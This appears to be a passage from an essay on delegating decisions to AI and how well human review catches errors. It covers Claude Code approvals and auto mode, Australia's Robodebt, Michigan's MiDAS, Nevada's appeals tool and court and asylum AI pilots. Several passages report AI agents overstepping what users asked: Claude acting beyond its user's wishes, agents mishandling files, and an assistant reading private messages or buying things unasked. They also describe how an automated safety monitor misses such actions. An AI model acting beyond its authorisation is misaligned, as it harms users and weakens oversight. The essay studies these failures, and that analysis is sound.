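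Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline could be due to habit, which is the most obvious explanation, to tiredness, or to the prevalence effect, since people who see fifty harmless prompts learn that danger is rare. The testers who got through fifty prompts may also have approved commands faster from the start. Anthropic doesn't say in its article whether the vendor placed the dangerous command at random. Even the early refusal rate is very low, so long sessions can explain only a small part of the failure.

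Records of ordinary use fit the experiment. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they still scrutinise some kinds of request. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do, and users have a stake in that. They also have more reasons to reject a plan than a command, since a safe plan may still be a bad one, so the gap between 3% and 39% overstates the difference in attention.

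Even people who say they review code carefully often approve an agent's actions without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the others. Knowing the dangers didn't seem to help, as 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved actions without a close look, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. These are self-reports, and heavy users may hear of more problems and also see more prompts and tire of them. However, the gap between those two groups remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

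Even an attentive reviewer can't judge some approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits any code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a company shouldn't take them as a sign of growing trust.

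### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in showing that people can safely let it run for longer. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a bad command. Both are reasons to expect a lower figure than careful professionals would achieve on their own systems. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas a real one might look like a sensible next step.

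People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones. The prompts used plain language, and 18 prompts are probably too few to form a habit. Unwanted actions were also common, so the prevalence effect had little chance to operate.

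In a second group, an AI model approved eight of the routine actions itself and passed the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven unwanted ones. That cut the number of prompts nearly in half, yet participants blocked only 53.9% of the unwanted actions. A third group set standing rules in advance, mostly chose "ask me", and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions that came up. Participants did not become more vigilant when they had fewer prompts. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might welcome the $12 insurance that the assistant added unasked, but the results are a reason not to assume that people will read a shorter list of requests more closely.

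The 89% for auto mode calls for as much caution as the 13.6% for people. A check that blocked everything would score 100%, so false alarms matter too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

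Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own settings and an AI model graded the harm, but the difference is in the same direction.

### When the automated check is the better one

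In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The new default delegates more to the system, which now decides on and carries out most actions without a person's approval. If the experiment is even roughly right, the new default also improves on what most users were doing.

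This complicates the case against handing over decisions under pressure. The loss of human review costs little where the review was already catching almost nothing. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of cases right and its reviewer catches 14% of its errors. Its remaining error rate is:

remaining error rate = AI error rate × share of errors missed = 10% × 86% = 8.6%

Out of 1,000 cases, 100 start out wrong and the reviewer corrects 14, so 86 people still get a wrong decision. All of the review time lowers the error rate by 1.4 percentage points, from 10% to 8.6%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a catch rate of a quarter to a third for doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients. At that rate, about 7% of the cases would still be wrong. An automated check that caught 89% of the errors would leave 1.1% wrong.

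A benefits agency can't assume that the 89% figure would apply to its own decisions. Auto mode checks for a limited set of dangers, such as deleting data or sending secrets outside the company, and many of them are visible in the command itself. A wrong benefits ruling may look like a right one until someone reads the medical file, and a second AI model may misread the file in the same way as the first. The agency would have to test both the automated check and its reviewers on its own cases. If the reviewers are good, the check could make things worse. Anthropic describes auto mode as "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reviews every action carefully, and still advises users to check Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

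## Benefits agencies and automated debts, fraud findings and appeal rulings

Benefits agencies in Australia and Michigan took staff out of decisions about debt and fraud years before language models could draft a ruling. Both agencies used fixed rules instead of machine learning, and both later repaid large sums. Courts and official inquiries have examined the two schemes closely, so their errors are much better documented than those of newer systems such as Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals.

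### Robodebt

Australians who receive unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every two weeks, and the more they earn in a fortnight, the less benefit they get for that fortnight. The tax office separately collects each worker's annual earnings from employers. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had long compared the two sets of records. It found about 300,000 mismatches a year, but staff could look into only about 20,000 of them, or one in 15.

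A mismatch between two figures doesn't establish a debt. Compliance officers used to ask the person for payslips and could request records from the employer if the person had none. In 2015 the department began testing an online system that skipped most of this work, and in 2016 it put the system into full use. People received a letter asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be six years old, the system spread their annual earnings evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result. The department was soon starting about 20,000 cases a week, as many as its staff had once handled in a year. Australians came to call the scheme Robodebt.

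Recipients now had to gather the payslips themselves. Shorey uses the word "heteromation" for savings that an agency makes by passing work from its paid employees to members of the public.

A simplified benefit with invented numbers shows how averaging creates debts that nobody owes. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and each dollar a person earns above A$100 reduces it by 50 cents, so it reaches zero at A$1,100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports no earnings and receives A$6,500. Her income for the year is A$26,000, and averaging treats it like this:

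average income = A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

benefit at that income = A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$50

alleged debt = 13 × (A$500 − A$50) = A$5,850

She owes nothing, because she earned her wages when she wasn't claiming the benefit. Averaging moves half of those wages into the fortnights when she was. Averaging would have given the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. Casual and seasonal workers were the most exposed because their income varies. A reviewer who only rechecked the arithmetic would find no mistake, since the sums are correct, but would see the error at once by checking a payslip.

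In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved a class action settlement and put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion. The government had claimed this money from some 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. Two mothers later told a public inquiry that their sons had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts.

The scheme continued for almost three years after its errors surfaced. In 2017, members of the tribunal that reviews benefit decisions began to set aside debts based on averaging. The department accepted each loss without appealing. Because the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, other recipients had no easy way to learn of them. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a Federal Court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato.

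The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law, which based each payment on what a person earned in that fortnight. Officials were told that the plan would need new legislation, yet the proposal that reached Cabinet in 2015 indicated that it needed none. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded that the practice was unlawful, but officials left its advice in draft and continued the practice.

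The Commission's account suggests that money motivated the scheme more than workload did. The 2015 budget promised savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures that included Robodebt, and Morrison had spoken publicly of the need for a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The unchecked mismatches also differed from an ordinary backlog because nobody was waiting for the department to process them. It had left most of them alone for years and could have continued to do so. The number of mismatches made the savings look achievable, and the shortage of staff made automation look like the only way to achieve them, but the decision to pursue the savings came from the budget. The scheme cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

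In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials involved in the scheme had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025. That September the government agreed to pay victims A$475 million on top of the refunds and the earlier settlement.

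### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced an ageing system with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. It compared claimants' records with employers' and treated certain discrepancies as possible fraud. Employers reported wages quarterly, and MiDAS sometimes spread them evenly over the weeks, the same mistake as Robodebt on a shorter timescale. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have been working while claiming.

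MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped checking when the benefits ended. If the person did not answer within about ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. Fraud requires intent, which neither a wage mismatch nor an unanswered questionnaire can show.

The claimant had to repay the benefits plus a penalty four times as large, so an accusation over $1,000 created a bill of $5,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds, and some people learned of the accusation only when it did. Claimants who appealed often won, and a group of them sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency stopped making fully automated findings later that year. It eventually reviewed all 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first 22 months:

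| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share wrong on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, about 44,000 findings, or 70%, were wrong. The error rate was much lower, at 44%, when staff were involved, though they may have handled different kinds of cases. Staff could have caught most of the errors and still had this rate, because even good review leaves many innocent people accused when a system sends reviewers mostly false accusations. Suppose cases with and without staff involvement began with the same mix of 85 false accusations and 15 real frauds in every 100. If staff threw out 73 of the false accusations and kept all the real frauds, they would have caught 86% of the errors, but 12 of the remaining 27 findings, or 44%, would still be wrong.

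A backlog doesn't explain MiDAS well. Claims from the 2008–2009 recession had peaked years before the system launched. The agency also cut about a third of its staff around the time of the launch, which fits a plan to save money better than a plan to clear a backlog. MiDAS even searched old claims for possible fraud, which an overwhelmed agency would be unlikely to take on. The state fund that received the penalties grew from about $3 million to more than $150 million within a few years. That doesn't prove officials wanted the false findings, but it gave them little financial reason to look for errors. The staff cuts may still have mattered indirectly, because restoring human checks would have required people the agency no longer employed.

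Michigan settled the federal suit in 2017 and refunded about $21 million. Lawmakers then reduced the penalties and required an employee to examine the facts before the agency could find anyone guilty of fraud. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that victims could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights. The state settled that case for $20 million, almost a decade after MiDAS began. The agency has since agreed to pay $55 million in a separate suit over its attempts to recover pandemic benefits while appeals were pending.

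Other software in Michigan still produces wrongful refusals. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026), in *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, describe Marie Noon, whom the state refused Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system. Noon was eligible, but it took months of pushing to get the decision reversed. Even as a "tech-savvy" former bank manager, Noon wanted to give up several times. An agency that counts only successful appeals will underestimate its errors because it misses the people who do give up. Pradhan and colleagues report that changes to comply with a new federal law are now inundating such systems.

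### Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals

Nevada had more than 40,000 unemployment appeals waiting by 2023, and the longer claimants waited, the more likely they were to fall behind on rent or car payments. Carl Stanfield, who runs technology at the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), told Route Fifty that more staff weren't necessarily the answer, because referees need specialised knowledge of the law. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service*, an entry for a 2025 award, attributes delays to limited staffing.

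Nevada approved the contract with Google in August 2024, after staff had already cleared most of the backlog. The tool uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that software searches a database of state unemployment law and past appeals, and a language model then writes an answer from the results. A referee still holds the hearing and has to sign the ruling, so the tool shortens the human step, whereas Robodebt and MiDAS removed it.

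#### How accurate is it?

The contract required state workers to judge 90% of the tool's rulings correct before the state accepted it. Staff tested it on old appeals, where a mistake couldn't affect anyone's benefits. According to The Nevada Independent, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed information in some of an appeal's documents. Christopher Sewell, DETR's director, said in March 2026 that both problems had been fixed. A referee can look up a law that seems out of place, but the draft may not show that the tool missed a document. To notice the omission, the referee has to remember the hearing or go back through the file, which is the work the tool is supposed to save.

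Before the state signed the contract, DETR ran what Gizmodo described as dozens of tests of the tool, and Sewell concluded that Google had "a solid product". Dozens of tests give only a rough estimate of a tool's accuracy. If it gets 45 out of 50 cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. Sewell later said that getting accurate rulings from the tool was taking much longer than expected, and the launch slipped to 2026.

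Nevada's chief information officer, Timothy Galluzi, told StateScoop in 2025 that the tool had reached 99.99% accuracy, which would mean one mistake in 10,000 rulings. To support that claim with the usual 95% confidence, the agency would have needed about 30,000 test cases without an error. The later delay over accuracy makes it very unlikely that 99.99% of complete rulings were correct. The figure may refer to something narrower, such as the accuracy of transcripts.

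Even if the 90% is measured well, it is hard to interpret because the state hasn't said how often its referees agree with one another. A tool that agrees with staff 90% of the time may be about as good as they are if two referees would reach different outcomes in 10% of cases, but it is much worse if referees almost always agree. The threshold also doesn't distinguish between simple and hard appeals, so a tool could pass by getting every simple one right even if it failed on most of the hard ones.

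#### Does careful checking leave any saving?

DETR's 2026 timings fit the earlier equation, where the time saved is the time to write a ruling by hand minus the time to draft it with the tool and review it. The tool drafts a ruling in 5 minutes, and a referee takes 10 to 30 minutes to check it. Writing one by hand takes three hours on average, according to Stanfield in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The longest rulings can take a full day, which the table counts as eight hours.

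| Time to write the ruling by hand | Saved with 10 minutes of checking | Saved with 30 minutes of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | −5 minutes | −25 minutes |
| 35 minutes | 20 minutes | 0 minutes |
| 3 hours | 2 hours 45 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 8 hours | 7 hours 45 minutes | 7 hours 25 minutes |

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the tool saves time only if the review is "very cursory". If checking takes half an hour, Shah's claim holds only for rulings that a referee could write by hand in 35 minutes or less. It could also hold for long cases if they need a longer check, since a hearing can last five hours and nobody can reread that transcript in 30 minutes. But the referee was at the hearing and so already knows much more about the case than someone who sees only the file.

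In 2025 Stanfield told Route Fifty that checking takes three to five minutes, a much lower figure. If a hearing takes an hour and writing the ruling by hand takes three, each appeal takes four hours. With the tool and 30 minutes of checking, the total falls to 95 minutes, so each referee can finish about two and a half times as many appeals. Cutting the check to 5 minutes brings the total to 70 minutes and raises output by another third. An office therefore gets most of the gain even with careful review, because the hearing still takes an hour however short the check is, but a further third would still tempt a manager with 40,000 appeals waiting.

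The procedure for disagreements might also discourage careful checking. A referee who rejects a recommendation has to revise the document, and DETR then investigates the discrepancy. Investigating is a sensible way to find faults in the tool, but it exposes referees who disagree to management scrutiny as well as extra work. DETR could reduce this problem by also investigating a sample of rulings that referees signed without changes.

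#### Results claimed before the launch

Officials were describing the tool as a success well before March 2026, when The Nevada Independent reported that its launch was still weeks away. In 2025, Stanfield spoke as though referees were already using it and credited it for a backlog that was "pretty much caught up". According to the award entry, the tool had cut turnaround times by up to 75%, and rulings that used to take days or weeks were now ready for review in minutes, which would be a cut of far more than 75%. The figures may refer to different stages of an appeal, or to test cases, and "up to" gives only the best result, so they can't show what the tool did for claimants in ordinary use.

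DETR was also replacing its underlying computer system. According to *Modern UI, Stronger Collections*, an award page from NASCIO, the national association of state technology chiefs, Nevada finished a two-and-a-half-year project in July 2025 that put unemployment taxes, benefits and appeals on a single platform. The project was partly meant to eliminate backlogs. Any improvement in 2025 could have come from this project, the falling number of pandemic cases or the referees' own work.

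*Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, has since described the tool as rolled out and noted that claimants can't opt out. The public can't yet judge whether the referees' checks work, because there are no public figures on how often referees change the tool's drafts, how long they spend on each one or how many signed rulings are overturned on further appeal. The agency planned for a committee to look for invented facts and bias weekly while it was adjusting the tool, but only quarterly after launch. A new fault could therefore affect three months of rulings before the committee's next meeting, unless referees caught it first.

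Ho, Martin and Perez argue that due process, the constitutional requirement of fair procedure, includes this kind of evaluation. In their view, an agency that can't say how often its process produces wrong decisions has a legal problem as well as a technical one. Perez is the former unemployment official who said that a tool should be at least as good as a human.

Nevada only partly fits the idea that backlogs lead to premature delegation. The queue seems to be why officials wanted the tool, but the agency held it back for about a year and a half after signing the contract because it wasn't accurate enough. DETR also dropped a separate plan to use AI for invoices when the software didn't deliver the promised benefits, so it was able to reject a tool. An agency driven mainly by its backlog would probably have launched sooner. With far fewer people waiting, each month of delay did less harm,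 which may have made it easier to be patient. Whether the launch was premature now depends mostly on whether referees catch the tool's errors.

### Software that checks human drafts

The US Social Security Administration also had a severe backlog, but its best-known AI tool checks rulings that people write. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that most people who appealed a disability decision between 2008 and 2019 waited more than a year for an answer. Nearly 110,000 applicants died in that period before receiving a final decision. About 1,500 judges heard the cases, and the volume led staff to develop shortcuts that usually, but not always, gave the right result.

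The SSA's tool, called Insight, checks a draft ruling and alerts staff to about 30 kinds of possible problem. If a draft cites a rule for people over a certain age, for example, Insight can compare it with the claimant's date of birth. It doesn't decide any part of the case or propose a particular fix, and staff see a reminder in its interface that an alert is only a starting point. In Nevada, less human checking means more reliance on the machine's ruling, but a judge who ignores Insight still has a ruling that a person wrote, so the claimant is no worse off than before the tool existed. Insight covers only certain kinds of mistake, so it could do some harm if staff came to assume that a draft without alerts had no errors.

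The SSA also introduced Insight gradually. In early 2017 some staff in the appeals office began using it voluntarily. The agency found that it didn't slow them down, and most of those who answered a survey said its feedback was accurate. All appeals staff had access by late 2017 and hearing offices by late 2018. This rollout comes much closer to passing the test for whether a tool was introduced too early, though the agency could be less strict about errors because Insight doesn't decide cases.

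The appeals office did use software to sort cases, but in a way that limited the harm from mistakes. One model estimated which claimants were likely to win, so that staff could take those cases first. It marked about 10% of cases as likely wins, when only 2.5 to 3% were normally won outright, so most of its positive predictions were probably wrong. MiDAS's predictions were also mostly wrong, but each of them became an accusation of fraud. In the appeals office, judges never saw the predictions, and a claimant wrongly marked as a likely winner got an earlier decision. Other people waited a little longer, but nobody lost a benefit or received a debt notice because of the model.

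The appeals office made time for this by raising productivity. After asking for extra staff and not getting them, it set productivity targets, reorganised the flow of cases and shortened the training of new staff from 18 months to five. Completed cases per employee rose from 94 in 2009 to 161 in 2017. Managers used some of that gain to move about 6% of staff into data analysis and other long-range projects, even as caseloads grew and a wave of employees retired. The office still reduced the number and age of its waiting cases. Less careful work might explain some of the gain, but that is less likely because the office was studying its own errors at the same time.

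The SSA also had a stronger reason than Michigan to care about errors. Michigan collected a penalty even when a fraud finding was wrong. When a federal court finds a disability ruling inadequate, it often sends the case back to the SSA to be redone, so bad rulings could lengthen the agency's own queue. Glaze and colleagues describe a database of why courts returned cases, which the appeals office used to find the policies behind the most mistakes and to retrain judges. The SSA's incentives were still imperfect, because claimants who never went to court bore their losses alone.

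There is little evidence that Insight made decisions more accurate. The SSA's internal studies linked its use to better work and faster processing, but people who chose to use it may have been more careful anyway, and formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited. Glaze and another co-author, Gerald Ray, worked on these projects at the agency, so they weren't neutral observers. Insight also didn't eliminate the queue for disability hearings, which remains today. But even though the SSA was under at least as much pressure as Nevada, for years it used AI to check its judges' rulings rather than write them.

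## Courts and asylum offices using AI to summarise and draft

Courts rarely let software decide cases, but some now use it to summarise case files or write first drafts of rulings. Although their rules usually leave the decision to a judge, a summary or draft can determine much of the outcome before the judge starts reading.

### How a summary or draft shapes the ruling

An asylum claimant might say at his interview that police searched his brother's shop in March and that he fled in May, then add on page 38 of the transcript that officers came to his own home in April. If an AI summary left out the April visit, police would seem to have targeted only his brother. A caseworker who relied on that summary could reason correctly from it and still refuse a man who qualifies for protection.

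A summary's headings also shape what the reader looks for, such as lies under "inconsistencies in the account" or danger under "risk on return". A draft ruling becomes the default because signing it takes less work than reversing it. As with Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals, omissions are harder to catch than false citations, because nothing in the summary shows that the April visit is missing.

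Judges have long relied on clerks to summarise and draft. Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond chatbots*, notes that courts generally don't disclose how judges use their clerks and research attorneys. Schwartz, a California trial judge, has about 890 larger civil cases and a third of one research attorney's time, so some help with preparation is necessary. Still, a judge can ask a clerk why a fact is missing, and learns over time which clerk is careless with dates. A fault in a shared model can also affect every court that uses it, rather than the one courtroom a clerk works in. A model does have the advantage that a court can test it on a thousand old cases before relying on it.

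### A trial with 1,559 judges

The largest experiment on AI in courts took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, who report the experiment in *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), worked with the country's judicial academy to give trial judges an assistant called JudgeGPT. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. For each question it retrieves ten passages, writes an answer from them and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

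The trial covered 1,559 judges in 118 district courts, roughly half of the country's trial judges. All of them had volunteered.

| Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in court work | March 2024, September 2024 or February 2025 |
| 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law | February 2025 |
| 182 | No | The same general course | February 2025 |

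Both courses consisted of six evening lectures with homework. The first taught judges to use JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and to check its answers against the sources. After 40 weeks, judges who took it had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts, while judges who had access but took only the general course had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50 prompts.

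Some of that gap may come from who signed up early. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the researchers first enrolled 979 judges, then held a second random draw for another 580 in October 2024. All of the first 979 received the tool-specific course, so only later recruits could be assigned to the other two groups. When Mehmood and colleagues compared the judges who started in March 2024 with the group that had no access, the March starters were 21 percentage points more likely to say they often used generative AI. Among judges who, like the comparison group, started in February 2025, the difference was 8 points and could have been due to chance.

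In the follow-up survey, 55% of the judges in the group without JudgeGPT said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares a purpose-built assistant with whatever tools judges had found for themselves.

#### What the judges asked for

Compared with the general course, the tool-specific course also led judges to ask JudgeGPT more often to improve or summarise text they supplied and less often to answer open legal questions, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit. The lecturers had warned that such questions tend to produce invented answers.

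Asking AI to improve text is safer than asking it an open question, because the judge already knows what the text should say. Someone who asks for better grammar can compare the two versions line by line, while someone who asks an open question may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. In the toy model, this means each minute spent checking an edit catches more errors, so careful review takes less time.

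Mehmood and colleagues classified about a fifth of all the judges' prompts as substantive delegation, meaning that the judge asked for a decision, the reasoning or a whole order and supplied little beyond the facts. One judge asked whether an accused smuggler was entitled to bail. The chat logs don't show whether judges followed the answers, but they do show that people will ask an assistant to decide even when its designers meant it only to help.

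#### Did the courts finish more cases?

Pakistan's court statistics record how many cases each district closes in a year, but not which judge closed them. Mehmood and colleagues calculated the share of each district's judges who had started in March 2024, and compared the change in closed cases between districts with many such judges and districts with few. This method implies that the median district, where the share was about 20%, closed 1,848 more cases a year than a district with none, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,201.

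If a fifth of the judges raised the whole district's output by 6.3%, each of them must have resolved about 32% more cases, unless JudgeGPT also helped their colleagues. Yet judges who took the tool-specific course averaged about one and a half logins and five prompts a week, and they didn't report working longer hours. Five prompts a week seem too few to explain such a large gain, though the course may have taught habits that saved time elsewhere.

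Other things could have inflated the estimate. The volunteers who started early were chosen at random, but the number of judges who volunteered in each district was not random. Closures across the country also rose from 3.3 million in 2023 to 5.0 million in 2024. Comparing districts within the same year removes any increase that was equal everywhere, but not one concentrated where many judges had enrolled. Mehmood and colleagues found no significant differences between more and less exposed districts before the trial, which is reassuring. However, their summary statistics list a maximum of 48 for the share of treated judges, and a share cannot exceed 1, so there is a mistake in either the table or the data.

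The district records end in 2024, before the two smaller groups started, so they can't show whether JudgeGPT would have raised output without the tool-specific course. The trial gives decent evidence that trained judges closed more cases, weaker evidence for the size of the gain, and no evidence on whether the training was necessary.

#### Would anyone have noticed worse judgments?

Appeals didn't rise in districts where more judges had the tool and the training. Districts average about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, and the rate in those districts was lower by less than 1%. These appeals go to another judge within the district courts. Appeals to the High Courts, and reversals there, will take years to show up.

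Appeals can reveal bad rulings only if enough of the people harmed by them appeal. Suppose JudgeGPT led the judges who had it to get ten more cases wrong per 1,000, and one in ten of the people wronged appealed. With a fifth of judges affected, the district's rate would rise by 0.2 appeals per 1,000 cases. The trial's estimates are precise enough to make a rise that large unlikely. If only one in a hundred appealed, the rise would be 0.02, which could easily go undetected in the trial. The extra cases may also have been simple ones that nobody would appeal, which would lower the rate even if rulings in harder cases got worse.

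The researchers also examined rulings that judges had submitted through the course. Length, readability and the number of legal arguments hardly changed. A language model compared each judge's earlier and later rulings, unlabelled, and rated the later ones better about 59% of the time for judges with the tool and training and 42% for those without access. That difference is only weakly significant. Two Pakistani lawyers who repeated part of the exercise agreed with the model on 71% of pairs and with each other on 73%, so the model's ratings of legal writing seem about as consistent as a lawyer's.

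But both the lawyers and the model saw only the rulings, without the case files, so a clear, well-argued ruling that omits a witness would score well. Language models are very good at clear prose, so this measure may pick up better writing, which is the easiest improvement for them to make, and miss omitted evidence, which is the most serious error. A better test would be to have experienced judges decide a random sample of the same cases from the full file, without seeing the original outcome.

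Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges to verify whatever JudgeGPT gives them. According to Nukta, a Pakistani court order on AI called for a "trust-but-verify" approach and cited a study in which GPT-4 invented answers to 58% of legal questions. That rate shouldn't carry over to newer models or to a tool that retrieves real rulings, but the trial didn't measure how often JudgeGPT invents answers.

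### American judges and their drafts

In 2026 researchers at Northwestern University published a survey of 112 US federal judges. About three in five used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, most often for legal research, but only about one in five did so weekly or daily. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower.

In July 2025, two federal judges had to take back rulings. Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out quotations that didn't appear in the cases cited, and Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that named people who weren't parties to the lawsuit. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* mentions that the Senate investigated both. The judges explained that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other,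 and that each draft went out before the usual checks.

In 2025 Georgia's Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case because it relied on cases that didn't exist. One side's lawyer had written the order, apparently with AI, and the trial judge had signed it without catching the fake cases.

It isn't clear that a backlog caused any of these failures, since an intern can also turn to a chatbot when the workload is light. The failures came to light because someone outside the judge's office could check a quotation or a citation. Rulings that rest on an incomplete summary would be much harder to spot, so the known cases are weak evidence of how common AI errors are. Judges also bear few of the consequences. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that a federal court upheld the immunity of a judge accused of outsourcing a whole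 ruling to AI.

#### The Los Angeles pilot

The Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States, began testing a tool from the company Learned Hand in February 2026. The tool uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to organise case records, research the law and draft documents. The contract is worth roughly $314,000. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, told CalMatters that six judges and their research attorneys mainly use the tool to research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings.

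A tentative ruling is a judge's provisional decision, which California courts often publish before a hearing. The losing side then has to persuade the judge to change it. If AI wrote the first draft, its framing could influence the judge and then the whole hearing. One Los Angeles judge told CalMatters that courts might "get stuck to that initial analysis".

Officials' accounts of the pilot are hard to reconcile. A spokesperson said that staff test the tool on motions the court has already decided, though the contract also allows its use in live cases. In the Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026), the supervising civil judge, Lawrence Riff, denies that judges use generative AI to draft orders. Both accounts could be true if judges have drafted only practice rulings in old cases. Litigants can't easily check, because the court requires disclosure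 only when AI has written an entire document, and a judge who changed one paragraph wouldn't have to disclose it.

The court is right to test the tool on finished cases, and the spokesperson said regular use remains months or years away. The requirements for the tool are less clear. The court says it holds Learned Hand to the standards it applies to clerks and will evaluate it every quarter, but Slayton didn't specify how. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias but had published no results by May 2026. Without a published threshold for acceptable performance, outsiders can't tell whether the court would expand the pilot because the tool was accurate or because its judges were busy.

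Emails from Riverside County, whose court is also testing the tool, suggest that workload has some influence on which cases are considered for it. Learned Hand's chief executive, Shlomo Klapper, asked officials there to list the motions "that generate the most pain". They named the most laborious ones and suggested that, in criminal cases, he focus on those with the largest paper records, such as challenges to death sentences. Choosing these cases makes sense for saving time, but a summary of a huge record also has the most to omit, and a judge is least likely to notice what is missing. So far only seven Riverside attorneys are trying the tool, mainly for research memos in civil and probate cases, and they don't use it for tentative rulings.

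Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, proposes that the judiciary run its own secure test environment for the newest models, so that courts could evaluate a tool without relying on the vendor's figures.

#### The Leveson review

In England and Wales, about 80,000 criminal cases were waiting in the Crown Court when Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, published the second part of his review of the criminal courts in February 2026. He supported using AI for tasks such as transcribing and summarising, with people checking the output, but not for deciding cases. The Ministry of Justice plans to give Crown Court judges AI assistants that analyse case material, research the law and identify cases that are ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Identifying those cases is within Leveson's limit because it does not decide the verdict, but it could affect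 how long a defendant spends in custody awaiting trial.

### Asylum summaries in the UK

An asylum interview in the UK can produce a transcript of 50 pages or more. In 2024 the Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, tested a language model that summarises the transcript for the caseworker. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers 334 cases in which caseworkers had access to the summary tool and 95 in which they didn't. Caseworkers with access spent 23 minutes less reviewing the transcript, a 32% reduction from about 72 minutes. A second tool, which searches the government's guidance on conditions in each country, saved 37 minutes per case.

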